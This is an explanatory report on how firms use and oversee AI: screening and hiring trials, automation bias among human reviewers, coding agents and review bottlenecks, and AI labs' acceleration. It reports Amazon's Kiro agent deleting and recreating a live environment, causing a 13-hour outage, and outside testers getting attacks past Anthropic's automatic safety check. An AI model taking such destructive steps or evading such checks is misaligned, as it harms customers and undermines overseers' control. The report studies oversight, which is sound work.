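*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes PRAIM, a study of 463,094 women screened at 12 German sites from July 2021 to February 2023. Screening with AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and about the same share of women were called back. These results are similar to MASAI's, which is reassuring because PRAIM was over four times as large and took place in everyday practice.

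But the radiologists chose when to use the AI. If those who used it more were also better at finding cancer, screening with AI would look better even if the AI contributed nothing. The researchers adjusted for differences they could measure, but there may have been others. MASAI used random assignment, which avoids this problem, so it is stronger evidence about cause and effect despite being smaller.

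PRAIM also tested a different arrangement, in which two radiologists still read each mammogram, so it provides little evidence on whether AI can replace one of them. Other researchers have kept both radiologists and added the AI as a third reader. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the ScreenTrustCAD study, in which this worked better than the usual two readers. Using all three readers might well be the best choice for a hospital with plenty of radiologists, but it doesn't save any of their time.

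### Could AI clear some mammograms alone?

In MASAI, a randomized trial of AI-supported screening, at least one radiologist read every mammogram. When its final findings came out, it was the only such trial that had reported results, according to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*. So at that point, no randomized trial had shown what happens when nobody reads the low-risk images.

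*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, a study of past mammograms, gives some idea of the risk. The version of Transpara that MASAI used gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening. If the AI had cleared everything below 10 without a human reader, the program would have missed the other 12.9%. A newer version would have missed 6.5%.

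If the older version's figure held in MASAI, detection would fall from 6.4 to about 5.6 cancers per 1,000 women. That is still more than the 5.0 that two radiologists found without AI, and only about 12% of women would need a human reader. This calculation is rough because it combines two different groups of women, and it doesn't show what would happen to interval cancers. Still, a trial of this arrangement seems worthwhile, perhaps starting with only the lowest scores. The main objection is that a radiologist could have found the 0.8 cancers per 1,000 women that the AI would miss.

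The newer version did not improve on every measure. It gave its top score to 44.5% of the mammograms from women who later had interval cancers, compared with 45.0% for the older version, so better software won't necessarily catch the cancers that screening already misses.

### What the two successes have in common

Both trials gave AI a narrow step, measured the results and left the final decision to a person. These features don't guarantee success. The Taobao agent also had a narrow job, Alibaba measured its results, and a supervisor could take over at any time, yet customers gave it much lower ratings.

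One difference is that a person judged every applicant and every mammogram, whereas the Taobao agent finished about a third of its chats without anyone stepping in. Human judgment may have helped, but neither trial included a group in which AI made the final decision, so we can't tell what the human contributed. Keeping a person in charge doesn't automatically make decisions better. In Agarwal and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, people who saw the AI's answers were slightly less accurate than the AI alone.

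Measurable outcomes let a firm find out when an AI works badly, but they don't make it work well, and they take time to collect. PSG could count job offers within weeks, but the MASAI researchers had to wait two years to count interval cancers. A hospital that looked only at detection and workload would have had good results much sooner, without knowing whether it was missing more cancers.

A more convincing explanation is that both steps were repetitive and left plenty of room for improvement. Recruiters often skipped most of the guide. In screening, about 995 of every 1,000 women had no cancer for either radiologist to find, so most second readings only confirmed that an image was normal. MASAI reserved the second reader for the images where another opinion was most useful. A shop can similarly send staff only the refund claims its AI is unsure about.

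Mistakes in the AI's step were also fairly easy to tolerate or correct. PSG had a steady supply of applicants, so a failed interview did it little harm, although the applicant may have missed out on a job. Losing one candidate in eight would be a serious problem for a firm trying to fill one senior post. In MASAI, a radiologist could still spot a cancer that the AI had scored too low. This explanation fits both trials, but two successes are too few to establish it.

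### What happened to the recruiters and radiologists?

Jabarian and Henkel do not report whether PSG cut any recruiters' jobs or hours. Saving ten minutes on each of the 40,103 applications in the AI group would free about 6,700 hours, the work of roughly 13 full-time recruiters over three months. The actual saving was smaller, because many applicants never completed an interview and recruiters had to review conversations they hadn't heard. In the company's survey, 68% of recruiters expected AI to have a major impact on them personally, and only 12% expected the impact to be generally positive.

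The published MASAI results likewise cover radiologists' readings, not their jobs. In the press text about the final results, which AJMC quotes, Gommers said that AI could free radiologists for other clinical work and might shorten waiting times for patients. The trial didn't test this, and it depends on what hospitals do with the time, but it is plausible where radiologists are scarce. Demand for screening may also grow, since recent guidelines recommend it for more age groups. Radiologists who read fewer mammograms might also lose some of their skill, as some endoscopists seem to have done after working with AI.

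## Setting up human checks that catch errors

The interview and mammography trials left every final decision to a person, but neither measured how many of the AI's mistakes those people caught. When researchers do measure this, they often find that people catch only a small share of the mistakes.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports one of the largest tests of human checks. Claude Code is an agent that writes and runs software, and in manual mode it asks the user to approve actions such as running a command. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers and, once in each session, replaced the text of a request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. They refused about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

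The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a programmer protecting real files. Anthropic also published the test to explain why it was replacing these approvals with an automatic check, so it had a product to promote. But real users don't seem very watchful either. They approve 97% of such requests, though most are probably harmless.

### Why people miss errors

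Automation bias can lead people to follow wrong advice (an error of commission) or to miss a problem because the AI didn't flag it (an error of omission). In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system that assesses teaching videos. They caught 51% of planted errors where the AI reported something that wasn't there, and 40% of those where it overlooked something.

The strength of the bias varies. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of it in nine studies and none in four. Many of the nine had online workers do tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. When experts did something close to their real job, the bias was much weaker or absent. Experiments with online workers may therefore overstate the bias among a firm's own staff.

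Even motivated people find it hard to keep looking for something that rarely happens. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 programmers complete six tasks each with a coding agent. In two of the six, the agent's code contained a planted mistake that the automatic tests didn't detect. The programmers knew that the tests covered only basic functions, but they fixed just 28 of 71 planted mistakes. In 79% of the cases they got wrong, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. A firm therefore can't learn much about how well its checks work by asking the checkers how confident they are.

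In two other tasks, the tests failed visibly. Programmers fixed a hidden mistake 12 times out of 24 when it came in the task right after a visible failure, but only once out of 11 when there was one correct task in between. These numbers are small and some tasks were harder than others, but the difference remained after a statistical adjustment for difficulty. A visible failure seems to make people more careful, though perhaps not for long.

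In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described the same problem in industrial control rooms. She cited experiments from around 1950 showing that even highly motivated people can't watch a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. She concluded that an automatic alarm has to monitor the display, and then asked who would notice when the alarm stopped working.

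Bainbridge's main argument is that automation leaves operators less prepared to take over after an alarm. Engineers automate the parts of a job they understand and leave the rest to the operators. As the machine takes over the routine work, operators get less practice and their skills decline. They also don't know the current state of the plant, whereas manual operators used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. When the machine fails, the problem is usually out of the ordinary, so operators need more skill than before even though they have less. Bainbridge thought the most reliable systems might therefore need the most spending on training. The first generation of supervisors can rely on skills they learned doing the work by hand, but their successors never had that practice.

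### Do people try less when the AI is better?

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua asked 181 freelance recruiters to review 44 job applications each and decide whether each applicant's mathematical ability was above a certain level. He knew the right answers because he had built the applications from the records of people who had taken an international test of adult skills. The recruiters charged about $40 an hour on average and could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

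Dell'Acqua randomly gave each recruiter no AI, or an AI that was right about 75%, 85% or 100% of the time, and told them how good it was. The 75% and 85% versions were prediction programs that software engineers had written for a study published in 2020, not language models. After 12 practice applications, the recruiters judged 32 that counted. These are the results for the 162 recruiters who passed an attention check:

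| AI's accuracy | Recruiters' accuracy | Followed the AI | Time per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 72.3% | | 20 seconds |
| 75% | 75.4% | 53% | 30 seconds |
| 85% | 74.4% | 74% | 19 seconds |
| 100% | 84.8% | 85% | 19 seconds |

Recruiters with the 75% accurate AI spent much longer on each application than those with the 85% accurate AI, a difference too large to be chance. The two groups' accuracy differed by only one percentage point, which could easily be chance. On a ten-point scale that also accounted for the recruiters' confidence, the group with the weaker AI scored about 0.2 points higher, a difference of borderline statistical significance. So the experiment is good evidence that people put in less effort with a better AI, but weak evidence that they made worse decisions.

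(The 53% is also hard to believe. If recruiters disagreed with the 75% AI that often and were still right 75.4% of the time, they must have caught about 24 of every 25 mistakes it made.)

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, notes that the AI that was 85% accurate would have done far better without the recruiters. For every 100 applications, they must have overturned about 11 more correct recommendations than wrong ones. Collins would therefore remove people from simple prediction tasks like this one rather than try to keep them attentive. He also notes that the instructions said the better AI had performed "very well" and the other "well", which may have affected how hard the recruiters tried.

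Recruiters given an AI that was 85% accurate were no more accurate than those given one that was 75% accurate. But the firm could have had 85% accuracy by using the better AI alone, so it would be strange to conclude that firms should buy a worse AI to keep staff alert.

### How cutting reviewers can cancel out a better AI

In an invented example, an AI agent decides 10,000 insurance claims a week and gets 3% of them wrong, which is 300 errors. Fifteen reviewers split the decisions between them and check every one. Each reviewer has about 670 claims a week, or around three and a half minutes per claim. They catch 80% of the errors and miss the other 60.

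The firm then keeps only five reviewers, so each has three times the load and just over a minute per claim. They catch 40% of the errors, and 180 get through. The firm expects a better AI to make up for this:

| AI's error rate | Reviewers | Share of errors caught | Errors missed per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 15 | 80% | 60 |
| 3% | 5 | 40% | 180 |
| 1.5% | 5 | 40% | 90 |
| 1% | 5 | 40% | 60 |

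The new AI makes half as many mistakes, but 50% more of them reach customers than before the cuts. The number of missed errors is the number of cases times the AI's error rate times the share of errors that reviewers miss. Because the share that reviewers miss has tripled from 20% to 60%, the AI's error rate has to fall by two-thirds from its original level to bring missed errors back to 60. If reviewers also become less alert as errors get rarer, and catch only 20% of them, 80 errors get through even when the AI's error rate is 1%.

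The cuts may still save money overall. If a reviewer costs $1,200 a week, the firm saves $12,000. With the original AI, the cuts lead to 120 more errors, so the firm comes out ahead if the average error costs less than $100. A firm that counts only salaries will miss the cost of errors, and it may also leave out what a wrongly refused claim costs the customer.

Reviewers also raise false alarms. The experts in *EduPanel* caught 44% of the planted errors overall and objected to 10% of the correct outputs. At those rates, reviewers of the 10,000 claims would catch 132 of the 300 errors and question 970 correct decisions, about seven for every error they caught. Someone has to sort out the false alarms, and reviewers who are usually wrong when they object may learn to stop objecting.

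### Which cases to review, and when

Having a person approve an agent's actions in advance makes most sense when the firm can't undo a mistake. Such actions may be a small share of the work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzed about a million actions by agents that customers had built on its models, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude classified the actions, and almost half of them were in software engineering. A firm could have people approve the irreversible actions and check a sample of the rest later.

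People may also check more carefully when they have fewer and more important things to approve. Claude Code users reject 3% of requests to perform a single action, but 39% of the plans it proposes. The higher rate for plans suggests that users read them, but it doesn't measure how often they catch errors, because many users who reject a plan probably just want something different.

Reviewing some cases carefully can catch more errors than rushing through all of them. In the insurance example, the five remaining reviewers could check a third of the claims at the old pace and catch 80% of the errors in them. A random third would contain 100 of the 300 errors, so the reviewers would catch 80 and miss 220, which is worse than rushing through every claim. But if the firm can identify the riskiest third and it contains 240 of the errors, they would catch 192 and miss 108. Reviewing only the riskiest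 third catches more errors than rushing through every claim if that third contains more than half of the errors.

How many cases people need to review depends on how well the firm can tell which ones are risky. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of cases with one system but 29.6% with the other. Presumably the second gave better warning of its mistakes. A firm that compared these systems only on accuracy would miss the chance to reduce reviewing by about a quarter.

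The firm also needs to check some unflagged cases. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates reviews for SNAP, the US food assistance program. When the AI flagged only 60% of detectable errors, 17 jurisdictions reached the target error rate by reviewing just the flagged cases, and 25 reached it by adding ordinary reviews. When the AI flagged every detectable error, the figures were 21 and 27, so ordinary reviews helped more when the AI missed more of the detectable errors.

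### Keeping reviewers alert

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarizes research which found that people rely less on an AI's answer when they are asked to decide before seeing it. Reviewers can't just agree with an answer they haven't seen, and they also practice the work, which partly addresses Bainbridge's worry about lost skill. But they have to do the whole task, so a firm that did this for all 10,000 claims would save hardly any labor. It could do it for a few hundred instead.

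Explanations from the AI are a less reliable way to catch errors, because they can make people trust it more even when it is wrong. They help mainly when checking the answer is much easier than working it out. Showing a reviewer the exact clause in the insurance policy is therefore probably more useful than showing them a fluent paragraph on why the claim fails.

Corrections should also be easy to make. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong label when this took extra effort. If approving a claim takes one click and rejecting it means filling in a form, reviewers have an incentive to approve.

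Rarer AI errors also make it more expensive to pay reviewers to check carefully. Suppose a reviewer values the effort of a careful check at 50 cents, and the firm pays a reward for every claim that turns out right. Checking changes the result only when the AI is wrong, so at a 3% error rate the reward must be at least $16.67 per claim (50 cents divided by 0.03) to make checking worthwhile. At 1%, it must be at least $50. Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that if pay depends only on the accuracy of the finished work, the amount needed to keep people checking grows without limit as the AI's errors become rarer.

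The proposed solution is to plant errors. If 2% of claims contain a deliberate mistake and a reviewer gets $25 for each one they fix, checking earns them 50 cents per claim on average, however good the AI is. A reward for each real error could cost the firm about the same, but reviewers would wait longer between payments as the AI improved. The theory assumes people care only about pay and effort, so it probably underrates conscientious staff.

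Planted errors are useful even without the bonus, because they let the firm measure what share of errors its reviewers catch. With 100 planted errors, a measured catch rate of 80% is accurate to within about eight percentage points. In the insurance example, the firm could have used this measurement to discover the fall from 80% to 40% before its customers did. The firm has to make sure the planted errors never take effect. In Anthropic's test, for example, approving the dangerous command didn't run it.

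Bainbridge thought it would be a mistake to raise the failure rate artificially, because operators would stop trusting the machine. She cited a study in which people with computer help did worse because they still made every decision themselves and then had to check the computer's. Reviewers may come to distrust the AI in the same way if the firm plants too many errors or doesn't tell them it is planting any. Telling reviewers how often errors are planted, and identifying the planted ones after they have decided, should help them judge how good the AI is. Feedback may also improve their work. The programmers in the coding experiment fixed 28% of the hidden mistakes in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing their results, although some of that improvement could be due to practice.

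A second AI can do some of the checking. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in its experiment. The human testers had refused only six of the 116 it missed, so requiring both to approve would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%. Outside testers who designed attacks to get past the check still succeeded 7% of the time after Anthropic had improved it. The company recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves, which makes sense only if they review more carefully than the human testers in the experiment did.

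### Who can stop the system?

A reviewer who sees the AI keep making the same mistake needs the power to stop the AI as well as correct individual cases. Little research examines this power directly, so the argument for it rests mostly on common sense. A firm could let any reviewer pause the AI's work on one type of claim after finding, say, three similar errors, and promise not to punish anyone for a pause that turns out to be unnecessary.

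When the AI is switched off, people have to decide the claims it was handling. If deciding a claim by hand takes six minutes, the five remaining reviewers can handle about 2,000 of the AI's 10,000 claims a week, and only if they stop reviewing. They may have full authority to switch the AI off, but the firm can't leave it off for more than a day or two. The cost of oversight therefore includes keeping enough trained people or having an arrangement to borrow them from elsewhere.

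People who can override an automated system also need a reason to use that power well. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch it to manual. She took this as a sign of how much people value their skill. Running the process by hand for a short period in every shift would have let the operators use their skill openly and kept them in practice.

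### How many agents can one person supervise?

*The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), which examines the use of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, found that 28.6% of users inside OpenAI ran five or more agents at the same time at some point in the period studied. Most users outside OpenAI still did the majority of the work themselves. These figures don't show how many agents a person can supervise well.

A supervisor can reach the limit suddenly as agents are added. Suppose each agent needs help once an hour, at random times, and each request takes six minutes on average. Ten agents would fill the supervisor's whole hour. With five, the supervisor is busy half the time, and a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of six minutes. The average wait rises to 24 minutes with eight agents and 54 minutes with nine. Long waits matter most where the problem gets worse in the meantime, as it did on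 Taobao, where people took over chats with customers who were already angry.

Even five agents may be too many, because the calculation doesn't include time to look for mistakes that the agents haven't noticed. A firm could start with a few agents and add more only while the supervisor keeps catching planted errors at the same rate. Training might help, but *ParallelPilot* (2026), which tests an interface for managing several coding agents, says it is still unknown whether teaching people ordinary management practices makes them better at supervising agents.

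Claude Code users change how they supervise the agent as they gain experience. In data from late 2025 and early 2026, Anthropic found that new users let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people who had used it about 750 times. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent), compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic thinks experienced users have moved from approving every step to monitoring the work and stepping in when needed.

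That is plausible, but interrupting an agent more often doesn't mean catching more of its errors. Someone who never approves individual steps has to interrupt to change anything. Only about a third of interruptions supplied missing technical information or corrections, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. People who reach 750 sessions may also have differed from other users from the start.

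An agent can take on some of the work of oversight by asking for help. Claude Code stopped to ask questions more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. These questions make a supervisor's job easier if they come at the right moments, but Anthropic didn't establish whether they do. They don't help catch mistakes when the agent is confident it is right.

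### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act sets duties for companies that use "high-risk" AI, which includes systems for screening job applicants and deciding who gets credit. Article 26 requires these companies, which the Act calls deployers, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Deployers must also monitor the system and suspend its use if they have reason to think it poses a serious risk. Article 14 requires the system's maker to design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it.

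An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed these duties to December 2, 2027, for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2, 2028, for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026). Even after those dates, an ordinary customer support desk will usually fall outside the high-risk category.

The Act requires more than a person's name on a form, but it doesn't specify what share of errors that person must catch. Wilson, Swana and colleagues argue in *Humanwashing* (2026) that companies use the phrase "human in the loop" to make AI sound safe without showing that the human has any effect. They quote Ben Green, who has studied governments' use of algorithms and wrote that oversight policies let agencies adopt flawed algorithms and "shirk accountability for any harms that result."

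Wilson and colleagues also point out that the law can give companies an incentive to add a token human. Some protections in the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, apply only to decisions based "solely on automated processing", so a company that adds a person to the process may owe the people it judges less of an explanation. Britain's data protection regulator says that human input must be meaningful, but Wilson and colleagues complain that companies rarely explain how they achieve this.

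This criticism is strongest where the firm sets the reviewer's working conditions but the reviewer takes the blame. In the insurance example, the firm's records would name an employee as the approver of each of the 180 wrong decisions that got through every week. Unless someone kept the figures on workload and planted errors with those approvals, the records would omit that the firm had given the employee 72 seconds per claim.

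## Coding agents in software companies and AI laboratories

Software companies have gone further than most firms in handing work to AI agents, and they keep unusually good records of who wrote and who checked each piece of work. A programmer who finishes a change to a program normally submits it as a pull request for a colleague to review. The reviewer approves the change or asks for corrections, and once it is approved, someone merges it into the main program. If the change causes trouble later, the team can revert (undo) it.

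*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) distinguishes three generations of AI coding tools since 2022. The first were assistants, such as the original GitHub Copilot, that suggested code as the programmer typed. The second could write and edit whole files while the programmer worked alongside. The third are supervised agents that take a task, work on it alone and submit a pull request, leaving people only to review the work.

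### Trials of assistants, and a surprise

*One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) summarizes the early experiments. In one, programmers with Copilot finished a set exercise 55.8% faster than those without it. A much larger randomized trial covered 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third big company. The paper reports an average gain of 26% in that trial, mostly among junior developers, with little or no gain for senior developers who knew their code well. Anything from about 6% to 46% would fit the data on the average gain. These trials tested the first generation of tools, so they are mainly of historical interest.

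METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, ran the best-known trial with experienced programmers. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), 16 programmers did 246 tasks on projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly allowed or barred AI use on each task. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, leading models in early 2025.

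The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI. Because the trial had so few people, the true slowdown could be anywhere from 2% to 39%. Still, the trial is a good reason not to judge an AI tool by asking staff how much time it saves them.

The slowdown finding is probably out of date. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial. Those ten now took 18% less time with AI, and the new recruits took 4% less, though either result could be due to chance. METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30–50% of participants held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One said they avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that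 would take them 20. The trial therefore missed the tasks on which AI helped most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder.

In November 2026, METR tried to avoid this problem by giving every participant AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and gave them eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. This was a small pilot on one task, and it compared two models rather than measuring how much AI helps compared with no AI. Trials that compare working with and without AI may soon be impossible to run with programmers who use it every day.

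In a survey by METR (2026), technical workers estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the first trial.

### A company that set out to double its output

Without randomized trials of agents, most of the evidence comes from company records. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, studied Microsoft engineers who were using Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot CLI in early January 2026. Over the next four months, these engineers merged 24% more pull requests than the researchers predicted from the records of engineers who never used either tool. Most Microsoft engineers already had older AI assistants, so the 24% is in addition to any gain from those.

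The engineers chose whether to use the agents, so the selection problem applies here too. The researchers repeated the analysis as if the rollout had happened in October 2025 and found no effect, which is reassuring. They work for Microsoft, which sells one of the tools, and they didn't measure code quality.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told its engineers to double the number of pull requests they merged within a year, and the company paid for as much AI as they wanted. By April 2026, around 90% of pull requests were labelled as AI-written.

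The company met its target after ten months. Developers' output increased from 21 pull requests a month to 44. He and colleagues can attribute an increase of about 1.5 times to individual developers' use of AI. The rest of the increase came in early 2026 among both AI users and non-users, and AI may or may not have caused it.

The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests that developers weren't meeting the target just by splitting changes into smaller ones. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. The AI was also cheap. By April 2026 the company was spending $856 a month per developer on Claude Code, or roughly $19 per pull request, not counting other tools or the time people spent reviewing.

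After adopting AI, developers produced 44% more pull requests in code repositories created since 2022 but only 12% more in older ones, and the smaller increase could be due to chance. The weaker result for older code fits METR's first trial, in which experienced programmers worked on mature projects.

### Reviewing becomes the bottleneck

Suppose a team has 400 working hours a week, and each change takes three hours to write and one to review. The team can finish 100 changes a week. An agent then cuts the human time needed to write a change to one hour. The team can now finish 200 changes, but only if it spends half its time reviewing instead of a quarter. If it keeps reviewing for 100 hours a week, it will write 300 changes and still finish only 100. If the agent's changes take an hour and a half to review because they are longer and less familiar, the team can finish at most 160.

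Something like this seems to be happening across the industry. Demirer and colleagues studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. The combined effect of all three generations of tools shrinks at each step toward a finished product:

| Measure of output | Level after adopting AI (before = 1) |
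|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human work that follows it. This is far below 1, so more AI code can't make up for a shortage of people to review it and prepare releases. Part of the pattern may arise because teams that release software every month put more into each release. But they also looked at four app stores and found no increase in the use of new apps, even though there were more of them.

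Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found a similar pattern at 718 companies, using records up to March 2026. After a company adopted coding agents, its developers wrote 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more pull requests. The number of tasks the company completed didn't clearly rise, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%. Reviews took longer, and reviewers left more comments and sent more changes back for revision.

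The company with the doubling target avoided some of the delay by having people review less:

| | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per reviewer | 1 | about 2 |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by AI | about 19% | about 84% |
| Received a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |

(The first row is relative to early 2025.) Total pull requests had tripled, while the number of reviewers had grown by only half. Reviewers wrote about as many reviews with comments as before and handled most of the extra load by approving changes without comment. Even so, an AI-written change took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than a similar change by the same developer.

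Not every study finds a delay. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), agents' pull requests got through faster than people's in every month studied. But more of the agents' pull requests had no review, and skipping review saves time.

### Did the code get worse?

At the company that doubled its output, the share of pull requests that reverted earlier changes stayed flat or fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after merging an AI-written change. This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but weaker evidence that nothing got worse, because a team reverts a change only if someone notices the problem and decides to undo the change instead of patching it. Code that works today but is hard to modify next year wouldn't show up in these measures either. With three times as many pull requests,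 even a flat reversal rate means nearly three times as many reversals.

Other records look worse. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, cites data from the analytics company Faros AI on 22,000 developers. By May 2026, individual developers were still producing more, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had all grown several times faster than their output. These are trends, not the results of an experiment, and a company that sells software for tracking developers has an interest in finding problems to track. (The review also says that METR's second trial left the original group's result essentially unchanged, when in fact it went from 19% slower to 18% faster. So its other summaries deserve some caution.)

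People may also be paying less attention to each line of code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) tracked public AI research and development projects and found that human reviewers were writing fewer comments per thousand lines. The decline also affected code with no detectable AI involvement, although AI probably wrote some of that code without leaving a trace. Cleaner code could explain the decline, but reviewer fatigue seems at least as likely, given how few dangerous commands Anthropic's testers refused late in a session.

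AI code review has so far been a disappointing remedy for the load on human reviewers. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) found that after projects added GitHub's Copilot reviewer, their maintainers had about 14% more comments to go through per pull request and reviewed 10% more pull requests. In a survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers who used AI reviewers didn't report less trouble keeping up. An AI reviewer saves labor only when people stop reading what it has already checked, and then its mistakes reach customers. As He and colleagues sensibly suggest, firms could set targets for human review as well as for output, and decide in advance which changes can go through without human review.

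### Amazon's outages

In February 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that AI tools had caused outages at Amazon's cloud division, AWS. According to Reuters' summary of the report, the main outage happened in December 2025, after engineers allowed Amazon's coding agent Kiro to change a system that customers used. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours.

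Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "not AI", and blamed a badly configured role. It told the newspaper that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", according to The Decoder, a technology news site. Kiro asks for authorization by default, and Amazon called AI's involvement a coincidence. The company said the interruption had affected one service, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had contacted it about the problem.

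The newspaper had also reported a second incident. Amazon first told the newspaper that this incident hadn't affected a customer-facing AWS service, and later called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Both statements could be true if the incident happened outside AWS.

The two explanations of the December interruption also conflict less than they seem to, because Amazon blames the permissions but doesn't dispute that Kiro made the change. As Amazon points out, an engineer with the same permissions could have deleted the same system by hand. But an agent chooses its own steps, so giving it unnecessary permissions is riskier than giving them to a tool that only does what the engineer tells it to. One of Amazon's new safeguards, mandatory review by a colleague before anyone gets access to live systems, would be a reasonable response whether one blames the engineer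 or the agent.

Amazon's shopping site had outages in March 2026. Press reports linked them to changes that engineers had made with AI, and said that senior engineers now had to approve AI-assisted changes by less senior colleagues. Amazon denied both that AI-written code had caused the outages and that such a rule existed. A company that did adopt this rule would make its most experienced engineers a bottleneck, and they would need time for the extra reviews.

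Amazon had meanwhile announced about 30,000 corporate job cuts, 14,000 in October 2025 and 16,000 in January 2026. The public evidence doesn't establish that Amazon replaced engineers with AI, or that the cuts caused its systems to fail. Companies cut jobs for many reasons, and large websites fail even when there have been no layoffs. The January cuts came after the December interruption, so they can't have caused it.

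The cuts could still have made later failures more likely by leaving fewer people who knew the systems well enough to review changes or repair damage. Testing this would require knowing whether the affected teams lost staff, who reviewed the changes that failed, and whether outages became more common in teams that lost staff than in teams that lost nobody. Amazon hasn't published that information. Its statement that it had seen no evidence of more mistakes with AI tools is equally hard for outsiders to check.

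### AI developers as employers

AI developers get new models first and use them to build the next ones. According to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*, AI generated 25% of Google's new code in October 2024, 50% a year later and then 75%, and human developers review it.

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI was writing most of its production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer the AI or contribute something. That figure doesn't measure how much work people did, because steering can mean anything from a one-line instruction to an afternoon of corrections. The company also reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress.

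Anthropic reports larger effects. In an internal study, its engineers estimated a large productivity gain, and the number of pull requests merged per engineer per day rose. METR's first trial gives reason to doubt the engineers' estimates, and pull request counts measure volume. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025.

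An eightfold increase in code does not imply an equal increase in research. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates that coding agents have more than doubled what an Anthropic researcher can achieve, assuming that the code is no more verbose and each line is worth as much as before. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree. The assumption is doubtful, since lines of code rose far more than anything else measured among the GitHub developers.

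For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR spent 11 weeks reviewing company data and interviewing about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the previous pace. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

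In November 2026, Anthropic said that, as an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research to make AI more capable. The wait gives the company time to find problems before it uses the model to help build a successor, but it will help only if the tests cover the kinds of work on which the problems appear.

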